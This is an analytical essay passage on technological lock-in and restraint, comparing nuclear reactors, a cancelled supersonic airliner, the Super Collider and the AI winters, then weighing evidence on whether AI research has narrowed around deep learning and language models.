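Models can show how a technology might become hard to abandon, but not how often this has happened. The historical record is mixed. One type of nuclear reactor took over the world market and still dominates it, but the American government abandoned a supersonic airliner after spending about $1 billion and a giant particle collider after spending about $2 billion. Funding for AI research itself collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

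### What a past case can show

One cancelled project is enough to disprove the claim that governments never stop a large project after spending heavily on it. But a single case is little help in estimating how likely cancellation is. That would require a full list of comparable projects, including those that continued, and nobody has such a list.

People also disagree about which projects are comparable, and the choice of precedent usually determines the conclusion. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and the history of technology, jokes in *No True Scotland* that everyone loves a game of "reference class tennis", in which players argue over whether AI is like electricity, social media or nuclear weapons.

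Pairs of similar projects that ended differently are more useful, because some difference between the two projects must explain the outcomes. The American airliner had a close rival in Concorde, and the American collider had one at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. For each project, it matters whether past spending made the project harder to stop, and whether stopping it ended work on the technology or only moved that work elsewhere.

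### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry heat away from the reactor core. Other designs use heavy water, gas or liquid sodium. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) explains the dominance of light water reactors as lock-in of the kind that Arthur had modelled. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and paid for a great deal of development, so the design had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. Each sale added to that lead, even though Cowan considered light water inferior to some of the designs it beat.

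*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, disputes that last point. It found that light-water reactors were the cheapest and most reliable in the government's own trials. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the trials, put most of its effort into light water only after rival designs had failed in the second round of demonstration plants. On this account, officials chose light water for its results, before the market had any influence. But light water already had the benefit of the Navy's experience when it entered the trials, so its good results don't show how the other designs would have done with the same funding. Cowan could be right about the head start even if he was wrong about which design was best.

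The orders that followed matter more for the argument about AI, because electricity companies placed many of them before anyone knew what a commercial nuclear plant cost to build and run. In 1963, the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse began to sell full-sized plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but the low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate what a plant cost and to order more without a fixed price. By the time the first full-sized commercial plants were running, at the end of the 1960s, American companies had already ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, nearly a third of the 222 gigawatts they ordered in the 12 years after the first private order.

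The cost then rose instead of falling. Gillespie and colleagues call this a "reverse learning curve" and give several likely causes, including larger and more complicated designs, stricter safety rules, and inexperienced buyers, about half of whom bought only one reactor. Orders stopped after 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Companies were still building some of the reactors they had ordered when the accident happened.

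Light water reactors displaced every other kind of reactor in the United States, but electricity companies then stopped buying reactors, an option that Arthur's model leaves out. The companies behaved much like the owner of the half-built data centre in the earlier example, who finishes one site but does not start another. AI developers could likewise remain committed to today's methods but stop paying for larger systems.

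Even the choice of design may not be permanent. Energy Intelligence reports that in 2020 the Department of Energy announced funding for several reactors that don't use light water, including one cooled by sodium and one by gas. However, that was 45 years after the orders stopped, and the department also agreed that year to put $1.4 billion into a light-water project.

### The American supersonic airliner

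In June 1963, President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed the previous November to build Concorde together, and the airline Pan American had just taken options on six. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a 1970s history that Princeton University later put online, describes officials who seemed to realise that such an aircraft was premature but saw no way to escape international competition. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market forecasts had found "no economic justification" for the programme. The officials' reasoning was close to Vinge's argument about AI, that anyone who holds back only lets someone else get there first.

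Kennedy did try to keep the option of changing course. He told Congress that the government would be able to redirect or end the programme at certain points, and he named three dangers: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is the bang people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft reaches the ground. They hear it in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route.

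All three dangers materialised. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung backwards in flight, then admitted that the machinery was too heavy. The aircraft grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the weight Kennedy had proposed. While accelerating, it would have produced a sonic boom with a pressure of 3.5 pounds per square foot on the ground. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder at close range. In 1964 the government had tested weaker booms, averaging 1.3, on Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of those polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

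President Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969. Part of the first concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde looked too noisy and too expensive to run. The second recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it anyway, saying his main reason was to keep the United States leading the world in air transport. Kennedy's decision points could not force a cancellation because they left the decision to the president, and fear of foreign rivals kept the programme going after the government's own experts had stopped seeing those rivals as a threat.

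Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. By then, opponents had had several years to organise, partly because Boeing's failed wing design had delayed the project. William Shurcliff, who worked at a university particle accelerator, had set up the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his evenings and weekends. In March, the House voted against further funding by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, according to MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707*. The House result would have been reversed if six members had changed sides. In May, the Senate rejected a final request for $83.5 million by 58 votes to 39, according to HistoryNet.

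Supporters told the Senate that it would be foolish to cancel after spending $1 billion, when 26 airlines still had orders for 122 aircraft. The argument from past spending is the sunk-cost fallacy, but the argument from outstanding orders is a reasonable one about future revenue. Most senators rejected both. They mostly argued about whether the aircraft made economic sense, according to HistoryNet, although environmental groups got much of the credit for the result.

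Boeing laid off 7,500 people at once, and its workforce shrank by 60,000 over the following year, according to HistoryLink. *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes the layoffs partly to a slump in civil aviation. It also describes how the federal government supported large aerospace companies that year. Politicians who wanted to protect an industry could therefore still drop one of its biggest projects.

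Britain and France persisted with Concorde, which entered service in 1976, although only their own national airlines flew it regularly. The economics were poor in both Europe and the United States. The outcomes probably differed partly because Britain and France had made commitments to each other, whereas Congress could end the American programme alone. American Heritage treats the choice of a swing wing as a lucky mistake, because it saved the United States from a commercial disaster.

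### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a project in Texas to build the world's most powerful particle accelerator, which physicists would have used to smash protons together and study what came out. Research began in 1984, President Reagan and Congress backed construction in 1987, and Texas won the site in 1988 against bids from 25 other states.

The expected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) kept rising. Early descriptions put it at a little over $4 billion, according to *Looking Back* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* reports that the estimate rose from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion in 1990. By 1993, when the project was about 20% complete, the estimate was between $11 billion and $15 billion.

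In October 1993, the House voted 282 to 143 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, as AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) records. The Senate then passed the spending bill 89 to 11. The bill had originally included $640 million for another year of construction, but Congress used that money to close out the contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. Senator J. Bennett Johnston complained that the country had lost its nerve after ten years and $2 billion.

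Half-built projects are hard to abandon only if their costs stay under control. The $2 billion did little to protect the collider because, unlike the data centre in the earlier example, the collider had no fixed total cost, and the estimate rose faster than the government could spend. After spending about $2 billion, Congress still had to find between $9 billion and $13 billion, more than the whole project was supposed to cost in 1990, so finishing it had become less attractive over time.

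The collider also had powerful supporters, but they could not save it. The Cato Institute's *Super Boondoggle*, a critical paper from the time, complained of "a tremendous amount of special interest support" and furious lobbying by the administration. The contest for the site may have helped weaken the coalition, since politicians from the 25 losing states had less reason to defend a project in Texas.

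Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that the Superconducting Super Collider was more than American physicists could manage, and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. He also thinks the cancellation ended more than four decades of American leadership in the field. The research continued at CERN. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* describes the Large Hadron Collider as "the sole candidate" for a new machine of this kind, and physicists later used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle they had long been looking for.

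### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a highly critical review of the field for the government's Science Research Council in 1973, and support for AI at British universities fell sharply afterwards. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, and wound it down about a decade later without the commercial success its backers had hoped for. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". According to Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), DARPA dropped it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

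The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, described how AI researchers had to use cheaper computers as they lost funding. In the mid-1960s, generous defence funding gave them access to computers worth $10 million. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

Computers improved quickly throughout this period, but researchers' budgets fell just as fast, so their machines stayed at about one million instructions a second for decades. The price of that much computing power fell by a factor of 1,000. If power were proportional to price, a laboratory that still had $10 million to spend in the late 1980s could have bought about 1,000 times as much computing power as its colleagues had. Researchers began to benefit from better hardware once prices had little further to fall. Personal computers ran at 10 million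 instructions a second in 1993 and more than 100 million in 1997. At that rate, they would have reached 1,000 million in about 2001, more than a decade after the well-funded laboratory could have.

Bostrom concluded that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s was no argument against its future success. He thought early researchers could not have succeeded because their computers had about as much power as an insect's brain, and that obstacle was disappearing. The later success of AI systems trained on far more powerful computers supports him. But people can blame almost any failure on inadequate hardware until better hardware arrives, so his argument was weaker when he made it than it seems now.

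The AI winters count against the claim that AI funding sustains itself. Governments funded the research for years, then cut the money when the results disappointed them. They had little to lose, because most of the work had earned little. The field survived because researchers could continue on cheap workstations and the computer industry kept improving chips for its other customers. A funding crash today might slow the most advanced work more, because that work needs far more expensive equipment. But researchers would still have much better chips, published methods and trained systems than they had in the 1980s.

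### Surveys of technological restraint

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, though he warns that many need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

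Other technologies were held back for stranger reasons. For centuries, hardly anyone in England built mechanical sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. French officials' conflicts of interest helped end the development of a train that hovered on a cushion of air. Maas thinks the overall record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected.

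*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people slowed or refused over worries about safety or ethics, though Grace guesses they would have been very valuable. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, the scientists who first learned to combine DNA from different species organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Hardly any countries pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and no treaty coordinates their decisions.

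She also argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even where nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence against the idea that people promptly build everything valuable. But the technology did arrive after a delay of about a decade, which is compatible with the view that such technologies are inevitable.

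Her other argument, which concerns AI more directly, is that developers have no economic reason to build an AI system that would probably destroy them, and might build one only by mistake. But here too, developers' beliefs matter more than the real payoffs, and those who most underestimate a system's dangers have the most reason to build it.

### Objections to the surveys

One objection is that many of these technologies were poor products, so dropping them does not show that people could turn down a profitable one. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel much further, and batteries did not begin to close that gap until recent decades.

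Maas accepts that decision-makers sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases, he attributes the decision to political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few, to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He also warns against assuming that a government that gave up a technology knew it was useless. His reply shows that technical failure is not the only cause of restraint, but a few cases of genuine concern are much weaker evidence than 160 cases of restraint would be. Until someone sorts the cases by cause, readers can conclude very little from the total.

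The total could also be too low. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, while plans that nobody carried out get little attention. Maas therefore thinks historians underestimate how often restraint has happened, and he is probably right. But a researcher who looks for restraint will also find more of it than someone who picks technologies at random. Suppose there were 160 genuine cases. If people had seriously considered 400 comparable technologies, they would have held back 40% of them, but if they had considered 16,000, they would have held back only 1%. Maas's list doesn't include the number of technologies considered, so it can show that restraint is possible but not that it is common.

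AI may also be too valuable for most of the precedents to apply. A hovertrain offered modest profits, and Teller's bomb was so large that it had no obvious use. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, because they had enormous military value and most governments that considered acquiring them still chose to go without. But other governments had the bomb when those choices were made, and some of the countries that went without could rely on an ally's. Their decisions show that a country can live without a decisive weapon, which is weaker evidence than a case where the whole world avoided inventing one.

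Nuclear power is a better precedent for giving up money to avoid a technology. *Nuclear power*, an AI Impacts case study of what it calls resisted technological temptations, estimates that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year to avoid nuclear power, along with thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. The Mechanize essay points out that coal and gas do nearly the same job, which explains why these countries could manage without it. But if the estimate is right, they paid a great deal for the substitute, so their restraint is more impressive than the essay allows.

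Some critics would exclude the oldest cases because they think we can learn little about modern societies from ancient and medieval ones. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism, because profit guides it. In *No True Scotland*, Maas replies that critics often exclude inconvenient cases by definition. If only societies that developed certain technologies count as real civilisations, then all real civilisations developed them. He also doesn't think the industrial revolution provides a clean dividing line, since historians still disagree about whether it depended on coal, printing, population or something else. He would accept evidence from all societies and weigh each case on its merits.

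That rule is sensible for a general history of technology and prevents some cheating, but the cases it admits should not all count equally. Maas agrees that recent societies more like ours may have more to teach. Private companies now pay for AI because they hope to make money from it, and Heilbroner thought this condition made technological change predictable. Japan's 250 years of restrictions on firearms should therefore count as evidence, but less than the American electricity companies' decision to stop ordering reactors.

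### Why some projects lasted longer than others

The four main cases differ in who paid, and in whether the work produced anything useful before it was finished:

| | Main source of money | Useful products along the way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | The government, then many electricity companies | Yes, in submarines and power stations | Design still dominant, but American orders stopped after 1975 |
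| Supersonic airliner | The federal government | None | Cancelled in 1971 |
| Super Collider | The federal government, with help from Texas | None | Cancelled in 1993 |
| Early AI research | Mostly governments | Few | Funding collapsed twice, then recovered |

The airliner and the collider each depended on a legislature that had to approve more money and could refuse. Neither project had anything to sell until it was complete, so supporters could only promise a distant benefit. Maas identifies similar features in other abandoned technologies: a long wait for an uncertain payoff with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He thinks these features are missing or weaker in AI, and that this makes restraint less likely. Bostrom makes a similar argument, that each step towards superintelligence pays for itself.

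Today's AI industry therefore looks more like the reactor business than like the collider, because it has products to sell and many companies in several countries pay for it. These advantages don't guarantee continued investment. The reactor business also had a working product and many buyers, but American orders stopped within about 12 years, after costs had risen with each new generation of plants. Useful products can keep a technology in use without bringing in enough money to fund ever more expensive next steps.

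Rising costs also hurt the airliner and the collider, so they may matter more than the number of funders. Four cases cannot settle this, because both cancelled projects had a single main funder, no early products and rising costs. The effect of public opposition is just as hard to isolate. It was important in the campaign against the airliner, but Congress ended the collider without any comparable fear of harm.

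None of the four projects stopped because people thought it might kill people, and only the AI winters held back a whole field. When Congress cancelled the other two, the work continued in Europe. That was tolerable for physicists, who could learn about the Higgs boson almost as well from a machine near Geneva as from one in Texas. But a country that cancelled a dangerous AI project would gain much less safety if a rival finished one.

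## Studies of AI research: has funding narrowed the field, and does the favoured approach lead to superintelligence?

AI researchers may have settled on one approach, much as American electricity companies settled on one kind of reactor. Those companies then stopped buying reactors, whereas AI funding is still growing. Most of the money goes to deep learning, in which a neural network, made of many simple connected units, learns patterns from large amounts of data. Much of it now goes to large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Concentrating on this approach should bring superintelligence sooner if the approach can reach it, but could cause a long delay if it can't.

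### Measuring the variety of AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for AI papers among 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work before journals review it. They sorted the papers with a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that often appear in the same abstracts. They discarded 193 of the resulting 750 topics as too generic or too hard to interpret. The rest included online advertising, medical scans and epidemics.

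They measured diversity in three ways. The *balance* measure depends on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, and a higher total means less diversity. With four equally popular topics, the total is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 85% of the papers and the other three have 5% each, the total is 0.73. The *Rao–Stirling* measure also accounts for how different the topics are, because a field that works on two kinds of neural network has less variety than one that works on neural networks and formal logic. The *Weitzman* measure adds up the differences between topics and ignores their popularity, so a topic with ten papers counts as much as one with ten thousand.

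On the balance and Rao–Stirling measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and levelled off from 2017. On the Weitzman measure, it mostly rose and levelled off earlier. The general pattern held when Klinger and colleagues chose the AI papers differently, used another topic model, and took the same number of papers from each year.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests. Diversity had stopped growing, and it fell in some tests, but only after a large rise. The measures also mostly depend on topics' shares of papers, and the field was growing fast. 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018. A topic that kept a 1% share while the field grew from 10,000 papers to 30,000 would go from 100 papers to 300. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of their measures may understate the range of ideas for this reason.

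Individual organisations seem to have broadened their research slightly between 2018 and 2020, even though the field as a whole did not broaden. This can happen if they all take up the same topics. For example, if five laboratories each study a different topic and then all switch to the same three, each laboratory covers more topics than before, but the field covers three instead of five.

### Whether companies are to blame

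Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company were less diverse than other papers on every measure they used. For each measure, they compared 30 random samples of 1,000 company papers with 30 samples of papers that did not involve a company. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Academics worked relatively more on health, ethics, law and older methods based on logic.

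The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues studied 188 of the most active ones and compared the breadth of companies' research with that of other organisations with a similar number of papers. All 12 estimates that used the balance and Rao–Stirling measures suggested that companies were narrower, but only three were statistically significant at the 5% level, based on the t-values in the paper. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. The main divide may therefore be between a few leading institutions and everyone else.

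Companies accounted for less than 20% of participation in AI research, so they could not have narrowed the field much through their own papers alone. But papers that involved a company were cited 26 times on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and they still received about twice as many citations after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author. These figures do not prove that companies led other researchers towards deep learning. Companies may have chosen subjects that everyone already found promising, and Klinger and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causes.

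Economists have a reason to expect private research to be too narrow. A company that funds an unpopular approach for twenty years pays the whole cost, but rivals can copy the approach once it starts to work. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers concentrate on the dominant technology even though society would benefit from keeping an alternative. They add that governments have similar incentives, because governments want quick economic results and worry about losing a race with other countries.

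### Who has the people and the computers

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson studied control over the resources that AI research needs. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces their article, which appeared in the journal Science in 2023. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up by the same team, gives these figures:

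| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In Canada, academics' demand for the chips used in AI grew 25-fold from 2013, and the national computing platform could meet only 20% of it in recent years. Academics probably have less computing power mainly because they have less money. US federal agencies allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

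These figures show that universities could no longer afford to build the largest models. Other kinds of research may have continued without appearing in the figures, because a list of the largest models leaves out cheap experiments with unusual ideas.

Both studies mostly describe AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Industry has kept its lead in building models since then. It now produces more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found no notable model from a university in 2024.

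Universities still write most of the papers, however. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied arXiv's AI category, which grew from 12,520 papers in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among the papers whose authors' employers they could identify, the share that came only from academic institutions rose from 62% to 65%. They left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, though a sample suggested that most of those were academic too. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 academic papers on large general models and 1,425 from industry, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

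Maganur and Kejriwal also found far fewer joint papers by universities and companies than randomly assembled teams would produce. For example, if 80% of authors worked at universities and 20% at companies, a random team of four would include both kinds 59% of the time. But this is a demanding comparison, since people tend to write papers with colleagues at their own institution.

### Newer evidence of narrowing

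Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. In computer science, papers became more alike at an almost constant rate over the decade, while mathematics and physics hardly changed. The trend began well before ChatGPT and may have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

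Bekkerman and colleagues studied all of computer science rather than AI alone, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the growing diversity that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2017. For example, if the share of computer science papers that use deep learning rises from 20% to 60%, the chance that two random papers both use it rises from 4% to 36%. Computer science as a whole can therefore converge even while researchers find more varied uses for deep learning.

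Studies of smaller areas support the same conclusion. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models have shifted research topics at 77 leading computer science conferences. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, 2026) examines a leading software-engineering conference, where companies took part in 23.4% of the research papers that used language models from 2023 to 2026, compared with 16.9% of the others. Just five Chinese and seven American institutions appeared in more than half of their countries' language-model papers.

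Corporate funding may also affect what researchers read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by the largest technology companies are more insular and more likely to cite recent work. But research with a narrow focus can still be original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a study that found industrial teams' AI papers more likely to be disruptive, which usually means that later researchers cite them instead of earlier work.

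Together, these studies make it fairly likely that computer scientists have converged on deep learning. It is much less certain that money caused this, because researchers would probably have moved towards a method that worked this well even if companies had spent far less.

Public research could sustain alternatives to language models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the intellectual foundations of generative AI came from universities. The US government has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. That sum could pay for many small experiments, but not for a serious attempt to scale up an alternative. Some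 academics also depend on companies for computing. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines how funding shapes the use of AI in science, and its own researchers received computing credits from OpenAI.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker proposed another reason why some ideas win, which she called the hardware lottery. An idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software that happen to exist, even if another idea is better.

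Suppose method A needs 100 steps to solve a problem and method B needs only 10. If the available chips can run 100 steps of A per second but only one step of B, A takes one second and B takes ten. Researchers will reasonably choose A, and chip designers will then improve the chips that researchers are buying. B falls further behind, even though it needs fewer steps and nobody has shown that it is worse.

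Deep learning won this lottery after losing it for decades. Researchers had introduced many of its main ideas by the 1980s but lacked the hardware and data to use them on a large scale. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks very well. Klinger and colleagues describe how success with GPUs then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers. This is close to Arthur's model, in which each adopter of a technology makes it more attractive to the next.

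But the same history shows that a good idea that loses this kind of lottery can recover, even after a long delay, if someone keeps working on it. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes hope from backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts the connections in a neural network. For decades it was elegant mathematics with little practical use, until computers became fast enough. He hopes the same might happen to his own work, though it could take another couple of decades.

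An alternative approach that needs unusual chips may have a harder time today. According to Stanford HAI, the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and almost all of it depends on one chip manufacturer in Taiwan. A small group with a promising new chip would have to compete with the biggest technology companies for factory space.

### From separate systems to general models

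Sceptics once had a good reason to doubt that commercial AI would lead to anything general. Companies usually built a separate system for each task. A translation system learned from translated sentences, and a system that sorted film reviews learned from reviews people had labelled as good or bad. Improving the translator did little for the review sorter, so a company could spend heavily on both without coming much closer to AGI.

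That began to change after researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. A transformer is a kind of neural network that can process many words at once, which suits GPUs. Developers found they could train one large transformer to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Grammar, facts and some forms of reasoning help with that prediction, so the model acquires some of each. Developers can then adapt it to particular tasks with extra training, or give it written instructions.

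Adapting one general model to many uses changed the economics of AI. Suppose ten businesses each want a different system, and each system would cost $20 million to build from scratch, or $200 million in all. If a general model costs $100 million to train and $2 million to adapt to each use, the total falls to $120 million. A law firm that wants help with contracts and a shop that wants a customer-service assistant now both pay for the same general model. When the developer trains a better one, both get a better product.

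Bostrom's argument that each step pays for itself is more convincing now than it was in 1998, because an improvement to a general model pays off in many markets at once.

A developer will fund a more capable model only if customers want one. A shop whose assistant already answers questions well may prefer a cheaper version to a more capable one, and the developer might then spend its money on making existing models smaller and faster. General models have not replaced every specialised system, and even a very general model could stop improving well short of superintelligence.

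### Evidence that the models keep improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each model completes. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in minutes.

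Estimates from METR and, for the later models, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) show very rapid growth:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

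If the horizon were 16 hours now and doubled every four months, it would reach a month of full-time work in a little over a year. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, it would take about two years. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so nobody knows whether the trend has continued since the spring of 2026. Work with a clear right answer is also easier to test, and perhaps easier to automate, than work that depends on judgement. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so its results cannot show whether AI will one day do things that no person could.

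AI companies report that their models are also taking over some of the companies' research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

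These numbers should be treated more cautiously than METR's, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and both companies benefit from looking advanced. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security (September 2026). In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the test suggests that AI's engineering has improved more than its scientific judgement.

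Even if the 26% figure is correct, research would speed up by only about 35% if AI did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious acceleration in 2026. AI may be making researchers more productive while the remaining problems get harder, or its contribution may be too recent to show. Researchers use models of AI progress to study whether such gains eventually compound.

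### The dead-end objection

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy (September 2026). He thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He left Meta to start a company to pursue this idea.

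LeCun has also argued that language models go wrong because their mistakes accumulate. If each word has a 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 words stays on course about 37% of the time, and an answer of 5,000 words less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on models never correcting their mistakes, and they increasingly do correct them. The growth in METR's time horizons would also be hard to explain if models could not complete long tasks. His point about learning from the physical world is stronger, because most of METR's tasks take place on a computer and so don't test it.

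The AI researcher François Chollet said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, its success had led companies to stop publishing their best research, and language models had taken attention and money from everything else.

Chollet had designed ARC, a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a different rule from a few examples. People found the puzzles fairly easy, but the language models of the time did badly. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the original version. A harder version, ARC-AGI-3, has the system play unfamiliar games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation,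 which runs the test.

These results are strong evidence that systems built on language models can deal with new problems. The newer systems do use additional methods, such as training by trial and error to reason before they answer. But the companies that built language models added those methods themselves, with the same staff and data centres, so they were not stuck with the exact method that Chollet criticised.

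His claim about delay is harder to judge, because nobody knows what researchers would have discovered without the boom. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, which supports his complaint about secrecy. But language models also brought in money that might never have gone to AI otherwise. If the share going to alternative approaches fell from 20% of a $10 billion budget to 5% of a $100 billion budget, their funding would still rise from $2 billion to $5 billion.

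Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, questions whether GPUs and the models that run on them are the right technology for reproducing what a brain does. He would rather see money go to specialised tools, which have already helped scientists. He also worries that governments might cut funding for education and clean energy to make room for AI, only for superintelligence never to arrive, but he gives no figures for how much money AI has diverted. Others share his doubts about the method, and most AI researchers in a 2025 survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

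### What happens if the approach is wrong

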